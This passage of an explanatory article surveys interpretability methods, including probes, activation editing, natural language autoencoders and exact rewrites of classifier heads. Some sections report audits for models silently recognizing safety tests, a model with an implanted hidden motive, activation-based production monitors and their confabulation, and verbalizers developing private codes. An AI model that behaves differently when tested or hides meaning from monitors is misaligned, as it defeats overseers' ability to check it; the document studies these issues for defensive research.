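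Their alternative is to train the concepts and the predictions together. The team, from the company Guide Labs, labeled over a trillion tokens (pieces of text) using a library of more than 33,000 concepts, then trained an eight-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, with a concept module just before the output layer. The module adds up contributions from the concepts and from a residual, so each logit is exactly the sum of those contributions. Because the concepts are on the path to the output, turning one up or down changes what the model writes.

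The concept module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Madsen and colleagues report that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also found that the penalty for including the concept module did not grow with scale.

This is a good argument for anyone about to train a new model, but it doesn't help a hospital that already has a trained one. Ordinary networks can also contain usable variables. The experiments on truth and logical inference found directions that affect the output, although the networks weren't trained to have them. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a given direction affects the output, so each one needs its own intervention test. Even when concepts are built in, the part of a logit that comes from the residual has no human-readable name.

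### Probes as detectors

A probe can be useful without explaining anything. The probe on the toy network is perfect at detecting whether a photograph was taken at night, even though the head doesn't use its output. That can even make the probe more useful. In the counterexample with logits 0 and Z − 2, it is right on exactly the cases the model gets wrong. Likewise, if validity is almost perfectly decodable while a model's answers are near chance, the probe identifies valid arguments more accurately than the model does.

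A probe that works on its training data may fail on new inputs. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect whether a language model was processing a true statement, but Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes could fail on something as simple as negation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* notes Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that the probes may have picked up features that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

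Klein partly remedied this by choosing among probes based on tests where the property and its suspected correlate have opposite values. For the service probe, these tests use reviews that praise the service and criticize the food, or the reverse. Someone has to think of the correlate before the method can be used. In the three settings where the usual choice of probe was sensitive to the correlate, the method reduced that sensitivity and lowered the standard score by at most 0.012 on average.

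A probe's output supports a statement such as "the activation contains evidence that this photo was taken at night". Showing that the network chose A because it was night also requires an intervention.

### Where the guarantee ends

Adding a probe keeps the system's decisions the same only if nothing acts on the probe's output automatically. Suppose a company attaches a probe to a chatbot and withholds any reply that the probe flags as harmful. If the probe flags 2% of replies, the network still produces the same replies as before, but users receive only 98% of them. The filter may be a good idea, but the company has to test the network and the filter together, including how often the probe flags harmless replies.

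Editing activations goes further, because the frozen network itself then produces a different output. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a way for people to correct a trained network by telling it which concepts are present. In their illustration, a network mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter, and correcting concepts such as "fierce" and "timid" changes the answer. A doctor could similarly mark the findings in a chest X-ray and let the network update its diagnosis. The method has three steps:

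1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activation z at an intermediate layer. This takes only a small set of examples with concept labels.
2. When a user supplies corrected concepts c′, search for a new activation z′ that minimizes μ × loss(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′). The first term makes the probe's reading match the correction, the second keeps the new activation close to the old one, and μ sets the balance.
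3. Pass z′ to the remaining layers and use the decision that comes out.

Suppose the toy network has a probe for a concept called "crest", q = sigmoid(4z₁ − 4), which reads only the first feature. For z = (2, 1, 1), the probe gives a 98% probability that a crest is present. A user looks at the picture and says there is no crest. With μ = 0.3 and ordinary straight-line distance, the best edit lowers the first feature from 2 to about 1.40. The logits become 1.9 for A and 1.7 for B, so the network still chooses A. With μ = 1, the edit lowers the feature to about 0.73, the logits become 1.2 for A and 1.4 for B, and the network chooses B. The weights and the user's correction are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on μ, a setting of the added component.

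If the user corrects "night" instead, the edit changes only the third feature, which the head does not use, so both logits stay the same for any μ. Even with an accurate probe, a correction therefore works only if the later layers use what the edit changes.

Laguna and colleagues measure this with what they call intervenability, the average prediction loss before the edits minus the average loss after them. It is zero for the night probe and positive if correcting the concepts tends to improve the predictions. In their experiments, such corrections could improve the accuracy of already trained networks.

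When nobody makes a correction, the network uses its original activation and makes the same decision as before. This no longer holds if developers follow the paper's other proposal and fine-tune the network so that corrections have more effect. On chest X-rays, fine-tuned networks responded to corrections better than concept bottleneck models did. The simplest version of fine-tuning retrains only the layers after the edit, so the probe's readings stay the same, but decisions can change even on inputs that nobody corrects.

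## Components that describe a frozen network's activations in words

A linear probe gives one number for one question, and somebody has to choose the question and label examples first. Other read-only components produce sentences. In LatentQA, a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, a language model receives an activation from the network under study and a question, such as what language the text is in, and writes an answer. Researchers train this language model on activations for which they already know the answer. In one training example, a user has told a chatbot to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The question is how the chatbot engages the user, and the correct answer mentions the paradoxes.

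Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. They found that an oracle's answers improve if it is first trained to reproduce the text an activation came from. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that oracles can only learn from cases where researchers can find out what an activation contains. An oracle can also make up an answer based on the question. When the team asked one of its own oracles about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Rewording the questions raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10%.

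### How a natural language autoencoder works

The same team, at Anthropic, developed the natural language autoencoder, a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder, the input is an activation and the code is English text.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the setup as three copies of one language model. The target is frozen and only supplies activations. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation:

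1. Run the target on a text and save its activation h at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network. Rescale h so that its length is 1.
2. Insert h into a fixed prompt that asks the verbalizer to describe it. The activation goes where the numbers for one token of the prompt would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description z, made up of four or five short passages.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which receives neither h nor the original text. This copy has only the target's layers up to the one that h came from. Learned weighted sums turn its activation at the last token into an estimate, ĥ.
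4. Calculate the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the squared distance between the activation and the estimate.

The team reports the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation).

Always guessing the mean activation gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the mean has an average error of 0.8 and the reconstructions have an average error of 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

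Training begins with a supervised stage, because an ordinary copy of the target has never received an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense when given one. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. Opus received only the text, so its descriptions are guesses about the activation. This stage typically brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4.

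Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer using a score instead of the guesses. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. Each description receives a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A KL-divergence penalty helps keep the verbalizer close to its initial style. The evaluated autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

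This component is larger than the network it describes, whereas components added to a frozen network are usually small. The verbalizer is a full copy of the target. In the main Claude experiments, the reconstructor has about two-thirds of the target's layers because h came from two-thirds of the way through the network. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The finished verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

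A verbalizer's size also affects how far its text can be trusted. Unlike a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, a verbalizer is a complete language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could draw inferences of its own and describe structure that the activation doesn't contain.

### What the training rewards

The target's decisions stay the same because neither of the other copies sends anything back to it. The descriptions may still be false or even unreadable, because the loss only compares two vectors. In some early runs without the supervised start, the descriptions became garbled while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up.

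The team therefore checked whether the reconstructor in its finished autoencoders relied on a hidden code in the wording of the descriptions. If it did, changing the wording should have ruined the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly.

A description can be free of codes and still be wrong about what the network is doing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterizes its role. In their example, a description states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to find the right vector. If so, deleting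 the clause about softening bad news would not affect the score. Replacing it with a false clause, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructor's estimate of the vector.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions of activations, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also hurt it more than deleting a false claim on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstruction score tracks how close the words are to the activation's content, and that true claims do well because they tend to be closest. The experiment tested only claims about the input text, which anyone can check, and not claims about the model's reasoning, which are the reason for building such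 a tool.

### Editing the description to test it

Stronger evidence comes from changing a description and using the result to alter the target's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit.

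The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor and subtracted one estimate from the other, which gave a direction Δ from rabbit to mouse. They then added this direction to the target's activation at the line break:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The test succeeded roughly half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

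This shows a causal link between what the text describes and what the model writes next, but the link is loose. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

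A direction built from the word "mouse" may also simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for a random odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and pushed the activation accordingly. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and pushing it in a random direction had less effect. Small changes to the prompt alter the result, which doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

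Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read this as evidence that the text captures the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but note that a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward certain outputs would respond to the push the same way.

The descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could verify by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's text mentioned Russian well before the reply began, in one case before the prompt contained any plausible cue. This led the team to look for and find faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In a separate test, Anthropic had an AI agent investigate a model with an implanted hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the agent identified the motive in 12–15% of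 attempts when it could use an autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

### How much of the text is false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer confabulated, or invented details that the source didn't support, at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Its descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The team therefore reads descriptions for their themes and gives little weight to single claims.

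In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that confabulation can get worse with training. They trained new autoencoders for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A separate language model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. An index gave equal weight to the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects. It rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. Both problems increased, but these correlations are for the combined index, not for confabulation alone.

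They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one source passage gives a performer's stage name, Jonn Hart, and real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen description correctly conveys that the passage reveals somebody's real name, but gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

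Text like this can still be informative. Given only the descriptions from the released autoencoders, a judge model picked the true continuation of the source text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. It also often predicted whether the target would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, scoring 65–84% on a measure that weights the three outcomes equally.

Lek and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions convey more than the general topic. If the source says that Alice lent Bob a book, a description that mentions only the lending of a book doesn't show who lent it. The judge answered each question twice, once with the right description and once with the description of a near-identical source that had a different answer. At the supervised start, the right description typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the wrong description did. Within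 a few hundred training updates, the ratio rose to between three and eleven.

A claim that the source text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. In the couplet, nothing before the line break mentions a rabbit, so a judge could count the rabbit as confabulated even though the steering test suggests that the model was planning to write it. Lek and colleagues say that their measure covers support in the source, not accuracy about the model's internal computation. It therefore doesn't help a reader distinguish an unsupported claim that may be accurate, like the rabbit, from an invented one, like Tracy Ellzell.

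The reconstruction score doesn't show whether the descriptions are plausible either. Lek and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which autoencoders with different supervised initializations reconstructed activations about equally well, but some produced more plausible descriptions than others.

### Flow-NLA: rewarding a range of possibilities

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to output a single estimate. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), pointing right, left, up or down. If it points right or left, the one-word description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities. If the reconstructor then outputs (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, averaging 2. Without the description, the same output has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

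More generally, when the activation and the estimate both have length 1, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. In the example, μ is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the verbalizer earns nothing for including it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text:

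x = ah + bε,

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor has to separate the activation from the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" settles the matter. The verbalizer's reward is higher the smaller the reconstructor's errors are, added up over noise levels from almost pure noise to an almost clean activation. In the example, "horizontal" earns about ln 2, or 0.69, more than an uninformative description, which is the amount of information gained by halving the possibilities.

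The new reward still doesn't check any claim against the source, so whether it reduces confabulation is an empirical question. In the tests of Lek and colleagues, it did. The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted:

| Target model | Anthropic's released autoencoder | Retrained with the standard reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
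| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA also reduced writing defects from about 1.5 per description to 0.9. The judge's accuracy in classifying the source text stayed within a percentage point of its accuracy with the standard method. Its predictions of the target's behavior were slightly worse for two models and slightly better for the third.

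This is a real improvement, but even in the best case, three in five claims still lack support. Lek and colleagues relied on automated judges. They also note that differences in how they ran the models make it harder to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone.

### Giving up the freeze to make claims checkable

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) argues that improving the verbalizer is not enough. Dingeto took one of the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. When the activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction remained good after paraphrasing and became much worse when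 Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depended on the general meaning.

Dingeto then built small artificial stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so the correct description was always known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstruction relied on. For example, a pair might use "lamp" for stories that contain a sword. A second reconstructor, which had not trained with that verbalizer, could make little use of the false words but still benefited from the true ones. A paraphrasing test could miss this kind of code because the paraphrase would still describe a lamp.

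When the verbalizer was rewarded for making claims that the reconstruction depended on, an independent audit found no improvement in its claims. The reward went up because the verbalizer had regrouped its sentences.

Dingeto's solution, RECAP, trains the target itself. While the target learns to predict text, small linear classifiers try to read chosen facts from one of its layers, such as which words have appeared recently. The total loss is

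language-modeling loss + w × classifier loss,

where w sets the weight of the second goal. Unlike a probe's training, this changes the target's weights, so that the chosen facts stay readable.

The language-modeling loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, and its unit is called the nat. The cost of RECAP depends on how much has to stay readable:

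- In the artificial stories, the loss rose by 0.001 nats.
- In Pythia-160M, a small language model, keeping 64 chosen words readable raised it by 0.010 nats, which lowers p by about 1% on average. The margin of error includes zero.
- Keeping 512 words readable in the same model raised it by 0.14–0.20 nats, which lowers p by 13–18%.

For the artificial stories, new verbalizers then described the chosen facts almost perfectly. In Pythia, with real text, only 44–46% of the words the verbalizer stated were correct, although the figure for an ordinary model was about 6%. The main benefit in Pythia was that a separate probe could check the claims. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When Dingeto simulated an attacker who replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the figures were 95% with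 RECAP and 51% without it, where 50% is chance.

The protection covers only the chosen words. For other words, the probe did no better than in an ordinary model. Further fine-tuning erodes readability within a few hundred steps unless the classifiers keep training too. As with ordinary probes, a fact may be readable even if the model does not use it.

Dingeto states that RECAP can't be added to a frozen model, so a team that has already tested its network would have to train it further and test it again. Even the average increase of 0.010 nats can hide changed decisions.

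### From audits to production monitoring

Anthropic used autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release, partly to check whether the models recognized safety tests without saying so. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in real use. The descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations showed signs of such recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

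No one can directly observe whether the model recognizes a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It fell or stayed level when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing the artificial style of a prompt would behave the same way. In the original results, the measure flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This supports their caution, because the descriptions reflected the topic of testing rather than a belief that a test was under way.

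Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the identifying and characterizing parts of a description separately, together with the error rate on claims that people can check. For the characterizing part, they suggest reusing the rabbit experiment. An auditor would edit the clause and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, the auditor can push the target's activation in the direction of that change and compare the target's behavior with what the clause predicts. They think an explanation should pass such a test before it enters an audit record.

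In May 2026, Anthropic also considered the method too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December the company was basing some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey explains that monitoring internal activity has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense. If a monitor blocks replies automatically, a confabulated description can change what users receive.

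## Rewriting the final layer exactly as interpretable parts

In an exact rewrite, the parts that people inspect also compute the logits, which keep their original values. This ties the explanation more closely to the decision than a written description does. An exact rewrite is possible when the final layer is linear, meaning that each logit is a weighted sum of the features.

### Splitting a logit

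Let v be the list of weights for one class, and let b be its bias, a constant that many heads add to the logit. If v = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ, then

z·v + b = z·p₁ + z·p₂ + … + z·pₖ + b

for every possible embedding z. In the toy network, which has no biases, splitting class A's weights into (1, 0) + (0, 0.5) gives the familiar contributions of 2 and 0.5 points for z = (2, 1).

Many image classifiers also allow a split by location. The encoder produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image, and the head averages them before applying its weights. It could equally well apply the weights first and average afterwards. If xᵣ is the feature vector at location r, and there are R locations, then

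v·(1/R) Σ xᵣ + b = (1/R) Σ (v·xᵣ + b).

The bias comes out right because the average of R copies of b is b.

Suppose the toy embedding (2, 1) is the average of (4, 0) from the left half of a picture and (0, 2) from the right half. Class A then scores 4 on the left half and 1 on the right, for an average of 2.5. Class B scores 2 on each half, for an average of 2. A's lead therefore comes entirely from the left half.

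The order matters if the head takes the maximum of each feature instead of the average. The embedding would then be (4, 2) and A's logit would be 5, although neither half scores more than 4 by itself.

### Class activation maps and TTE-CAM

The grid of local scores for one class is its class activation map. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced these maps to show which regions of an image a classifier relies on. Some popular networks of the time did not end in averaging and one linear layer, so Zhou and colleagues removed layers from three of them, added new ones and trained them further. The modified networks were therefore not exact rewrites. The share of ImageNet pictures for which the right class was missing from the network's top five guesses rose from 11.4% to 12.2% for VGGnet and from 19.5% to 26.3% for AlexNet. ResNets,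 a later family of image networks, already end in averaging and one linear layer, so they need no such changes.

*TTE-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) builds the map into the network. It removes the averaging step and replaces the linear layer with a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same weighted sums separately at every location. The convolution's weights are copied from the original layer, so it needs no training. The network then averages each class's map to get the logit. By the equation above, this average equals the original logit as long as the bias is copied too.

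They applied this to two ResNet-50 networks. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina with 89.9% accuracy, and the other detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 95.3% accuracy. The paper gives only one set of figures for each task, with no separate figures for the original network. The original and rewritten networks are algebraically equivalent, apart from rounding, but counting changed decisions would have been an easy way to check for programming mistakes.

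Djoumessi and Berens state that the TTE-CAM maps are identical to ordinary class activation maps. Two maps that contain the same numbers and describe the same function are equally faithful, yet Djoumessi and Berens argue that maps made after the fact are inherently unfaithful because they do not drive the output, whereas the TTE-CAM maps do. The TTE-CAM maps were also no better at finding disease. On the retina images, their ten most highlighted regions scored 0.33 for overlap with annotated lesions, the same as ordinary class activation maps, while two other common methods scored 0.39.

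The gain is convenience, because the network produces the maps for all classes in the same pass as the decision, with no gradients or extra software. This may make it easier to deploy and audit. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) had already described the algebra, which swaps the averaging and the linear layer, as known.

TTE-CAM requires the number of features at each location to match the number of classifier inputs, so it works for ResNets and DenseNets but not for VGG. Djoumessi and Berens leave vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to future work.

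### Post-hoc part-prototype networks

A class activation map shows where the evidence for a class is, but not what the evidence consists of. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* combines both splits. Each of its part vectors, such as the one for a bird's wing, has its own heatmap, and the averages of the heatmaps add up to the logit. The method finds the parts for each class in three steps:

1. Run the encoder on training images of the class and stack the feature vectors from all locations into a table F. Approximate F by a product EP, where P lists k part vectors and E records how strongly each part appears at each location. This is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), in which no entry of E or P may be negative. Parts can therefore only add to each other and never cancel, which tends to produce recognizable pieces of an object.
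2. Multiply each part pᵢ by a number αᵢ, choosing these numbers to bring Σ αᵢpᵢ as close as possible to the class's weights v.
3. Calculate the residual, R = v − Σ αᵢpᵢ. Split it into k pieces rᵢ and add one to each part, so that the final parts are αᵢpᵢ + rᵢ. Choose the pieces so that the heatmap of each rᵢ, after normalization, looks as similar as possible to that of pᵢ.

In the third step, an optimizer picks all but one of the pieces of R, and the last piece is whatever remains. The parts therefore add up to v even if the optimizer does a poor job.

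The residual can determine which class the network chooses. Suppose NMF finds the single part (1, 1) for both classes of the toy network. The best α is 0.75 in each case, so for z = (2, 1) the part contributes 2.25 to both A and B. The residuals are (0.25, −0.25) for A and (−0.25, 0.25) for B. They contribute +0.25 to A and −0.25 to B, so A wins only because of the residuals. With only one part per class, the third step puts the whole residual back into that part, so the resulting part is just the class's original weights.

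The results were similar on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without the residual, a ResNet34 classified 16.4% of images correctly with three parts per class and 28.4% with ten. Adding the residual raised accuracy to 75.1% with three, five or ten parts. NMF had found parts that people can recognize, but most of the information needed to tell classes apart was in the residual.

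The heatmap constraint is meant to preserve a part's meaning when the part absorbs its share of the residual, but it only compares where two heatmaps are active. A wing's color and shape are in the same place, so a part could switch from representing one to representing the other with little change in its heatmap.

The paper also tested a vision transformer. The usual setup feeds a special summary vector into the head and reaches 80.7%. To get a grid of locations, the researchers instead fed in the average of the transformer's patch features, which reached 76.3%. The rewrite is exact for this averaged version, which is a different model from the usual one.

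### How good the parts are

Accuracy can't measure the quality of an exact rewrite, because a senseless split would have the same accuracy. The paper therefore uses two scores from *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022). Both rely on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species in which people have marked the positions of body parts.

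Both scores depend on which marked body parts are inside a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the peak of a part's heatmap. A part vector is consistent if the same body part is in the box for at least 80% of the test images of its class. The consistency score is the share of part vectors that are consistent. The stability score is the average share of images for which the body parts in the box stay the same after random noise is added to the image.

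*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* compares its results with earlier networks that learn their parts during training, including the base version of the network by Huang and colleagues. It had the best consistency on four of the five encoders. But Huang and colleagues also have a full version with two extra modules, which the paper leaves out. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the exact rewrite with three parts per class, and the second is for that full version:

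| Encoder | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 62.3 vs. 70.6 | 79.5 vs. 72.1 | 82.3 vs. 84.0 |
| ResNet152 | 60.0 vs. 62.1 | 76.0 vs. 70.8 | 86.2 vs. 85.1 |
| VGG19 | 49.7 vs. 56.5 | 56.9 vs. 63.5 | 81.2 vs. 82.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 65.2 vs. 68.1 | 82.8 vs. 67.6 | 84.1 vs. 85.4 |
| DenseNet161 | 60.0 vs. 72.0 | 80.7 vs. 71.8 | 85.9 vs. 86.5 |

The full version is more consistent on every encoder, but the exact rewrite is more stable on four out of five, a respectable result for a method that doesn't change the network. Still, between a third and a half of the exact rewrite's part vectors fail the consistency test, so a label such as "wing" would often be wrong for a sizable share of images.

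The exact rewrite has a clearer advantage on ImageNet. Two earlier part-based designs reduced accuracy to 65.5% and 63.4% when attached to the same ResNet34, and two others ran out of memory.

In an ablation, the researchers dropped the heatmap constraint and divided the residual among the parts in proportion to the numbers αᵢ. The logits were the same, but the parts were far less consistent and stable. With five or ten parts per class, the constrained version scored better than even the original NMF parts.

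### Many explanations for one logit

The weights for class A also equal (3, −2) + (−2, 2.5). For z = (2, 1), these parts contribute 4 and −1.5, so the logit is still 2.5. Both parts support A in the first split, but the second part counts against it in this one. Both splits are exact for every embedding, so comparing outputs cannot show which is the better explanation.

With k parts, anyone can choose k − 1 of them freely and set the last to whatever is left. For a ResNet34, which has 512 features, a split into three parts leaves 1,024 numbers per class to choose freely.

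*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* calls its explanations faithful because they satisfy several axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires the contributions to add up to the prediction. Completeness alone does not determine what the contributions are, since a prediction of 2.5 can be split into 4 and −1.5 or into 2 and 0.5.

*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) presents a second exact method. It multiplies the feature vector at each location by an invertible matrix U and multiplies the head's weights by U⁻¹, which cancels the change. The "yellow belly" and "striped wing" concepts in the first section were a small example. Any invertible U leaves the logits unchanged, so *EPIC* trains U to maximize purity. A new feature's purity is its value at the location where it is strongest, divided by the length of the whole feature vector there. A purity of 1 means that no other feature is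 active at that location.

On ImageNet, accuracy was the same to the first decimal place for all five networks tested. However, the explanation people see is incomplete because it shows only the few features with the largest positive contributions. For example, if a class's logit of 2.5 is split into 4 and −1.5, the explanation would show only the 4.

Borycki and colleagues also asked 60 people per dataset to judge from an explanation whether the network's prediction was right. On ImageNet, participants recognized 64% of the correct predictions but only 45% of the wrong ones. On the bird photographs, the figures were 61% and 29%. Borycki and colleagues note that other explanation methods have the same problem. A guarantee that the explanation adds up to the network's logit doesn't help a user notice that the network is mistaken.

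Heatmaps are ambiguous in another way, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that adding the same amount to one feature's weight for every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged but alters the maps. In the toy network, subtracting 1 from the first weight of both classes gives weights of (0, 0.5) for A and (−0.5, 1) for B. The logits become 0.5 and 0, so A still has a probability of 62%. But A's map changes from 4 on the left and 1 on the right to 0 on the left and 1 on the right, which moves the highlighted region from the left side of the picture to the right.

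Oh and Noh train a second head that scores each class separately, and draw the maps from it while the original head makes the decisions. With a ResNet-50 on bird photographs, they masked each image with its map and measured the average drop in the predicted class's score. Using the second head reduced this drop from 44% to 14%, but increased it for some other combinations of network and dataset. The second head reads from the network without affecting it, so the decisions stay the same, but its maps no longer explain exactly how the original head makes them.

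Subtracting one class's map from the other's requires no training. A's map minus B's is 2 on the left and −1 on the right, both before and after the weights change. The difference also shows why the network chose A over B, which is more useful to know.

### Choosing among exact splits

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, examine when an algorithm is guaranteed to recover from image embeddings the concepts that generated the images. Independent component analysis, a classical method, succeeds if the concepts are statistically independent and at most one of them follows a bell curve. Real concepts are often correlated, like the wing and head colors of birds. Leemann and colleagues prove that two new methods can handle correlated concepts, but these require, for example, that each concept affects different pixels. Both methods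 also require the embedding to be a linear mixture of the concepts. None of these guarantees covers the NMF procedure.

The same difficulty affects attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could replicate a network's behavior and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

Calling a class's weights a "prototype" can overstate how much they resemble the class. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) shows that any image network with averaging and a linear head already counts as a prototype model, with each class's weights as its prototype. But on three datasets, the average cosine similarity between those weights and the embeddings of the same class was only about 0.5 (an angle of roughly 60 degrees). Training favors weights that separate a class from the others, and these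 need not resemble a typical member. Nearest-prototype heads use vectors closer to the data, but they replace the original head. In an exact rewrite, the parts must add up to the original weights, even if those weights are not typical of the class.

A more transparent option is to keep the residual as a separate, unnamed part. The sum is still exact, and a reader can see how much of the logit the named parts account for. In the NMF example, the display would show 2.25 points from the shared part for each class, and +0.25 and −0.25 from the residual. This makes it clear that the named part did not determine the decision. Some methods for language models keep a similar error term.

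*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods that leave out the residual, reconstructing the embedding from concepts and passing only the reconstruction to the head. If the reconstruction and the head are both linear, the concepts' contributions and a constant add up exactly to the logit computed from the reconstruction. The typical gap between this logit and the original is at most the reconstruction error times a constant that depends on the head. This bound still allows decisions to change when the top two logits are close.

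### The encoder stays opaque

All of these rewrites start with features the encoder has already computed. In the toy network, they can show that the first feature contributed 2 points to class A, but not why the encoder gave that feature a value of 2. If the feature responds to a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, the rewritten head will correctly attribute the decision to that feature, but a label such as "dense tissue" may hide the watermark's role.

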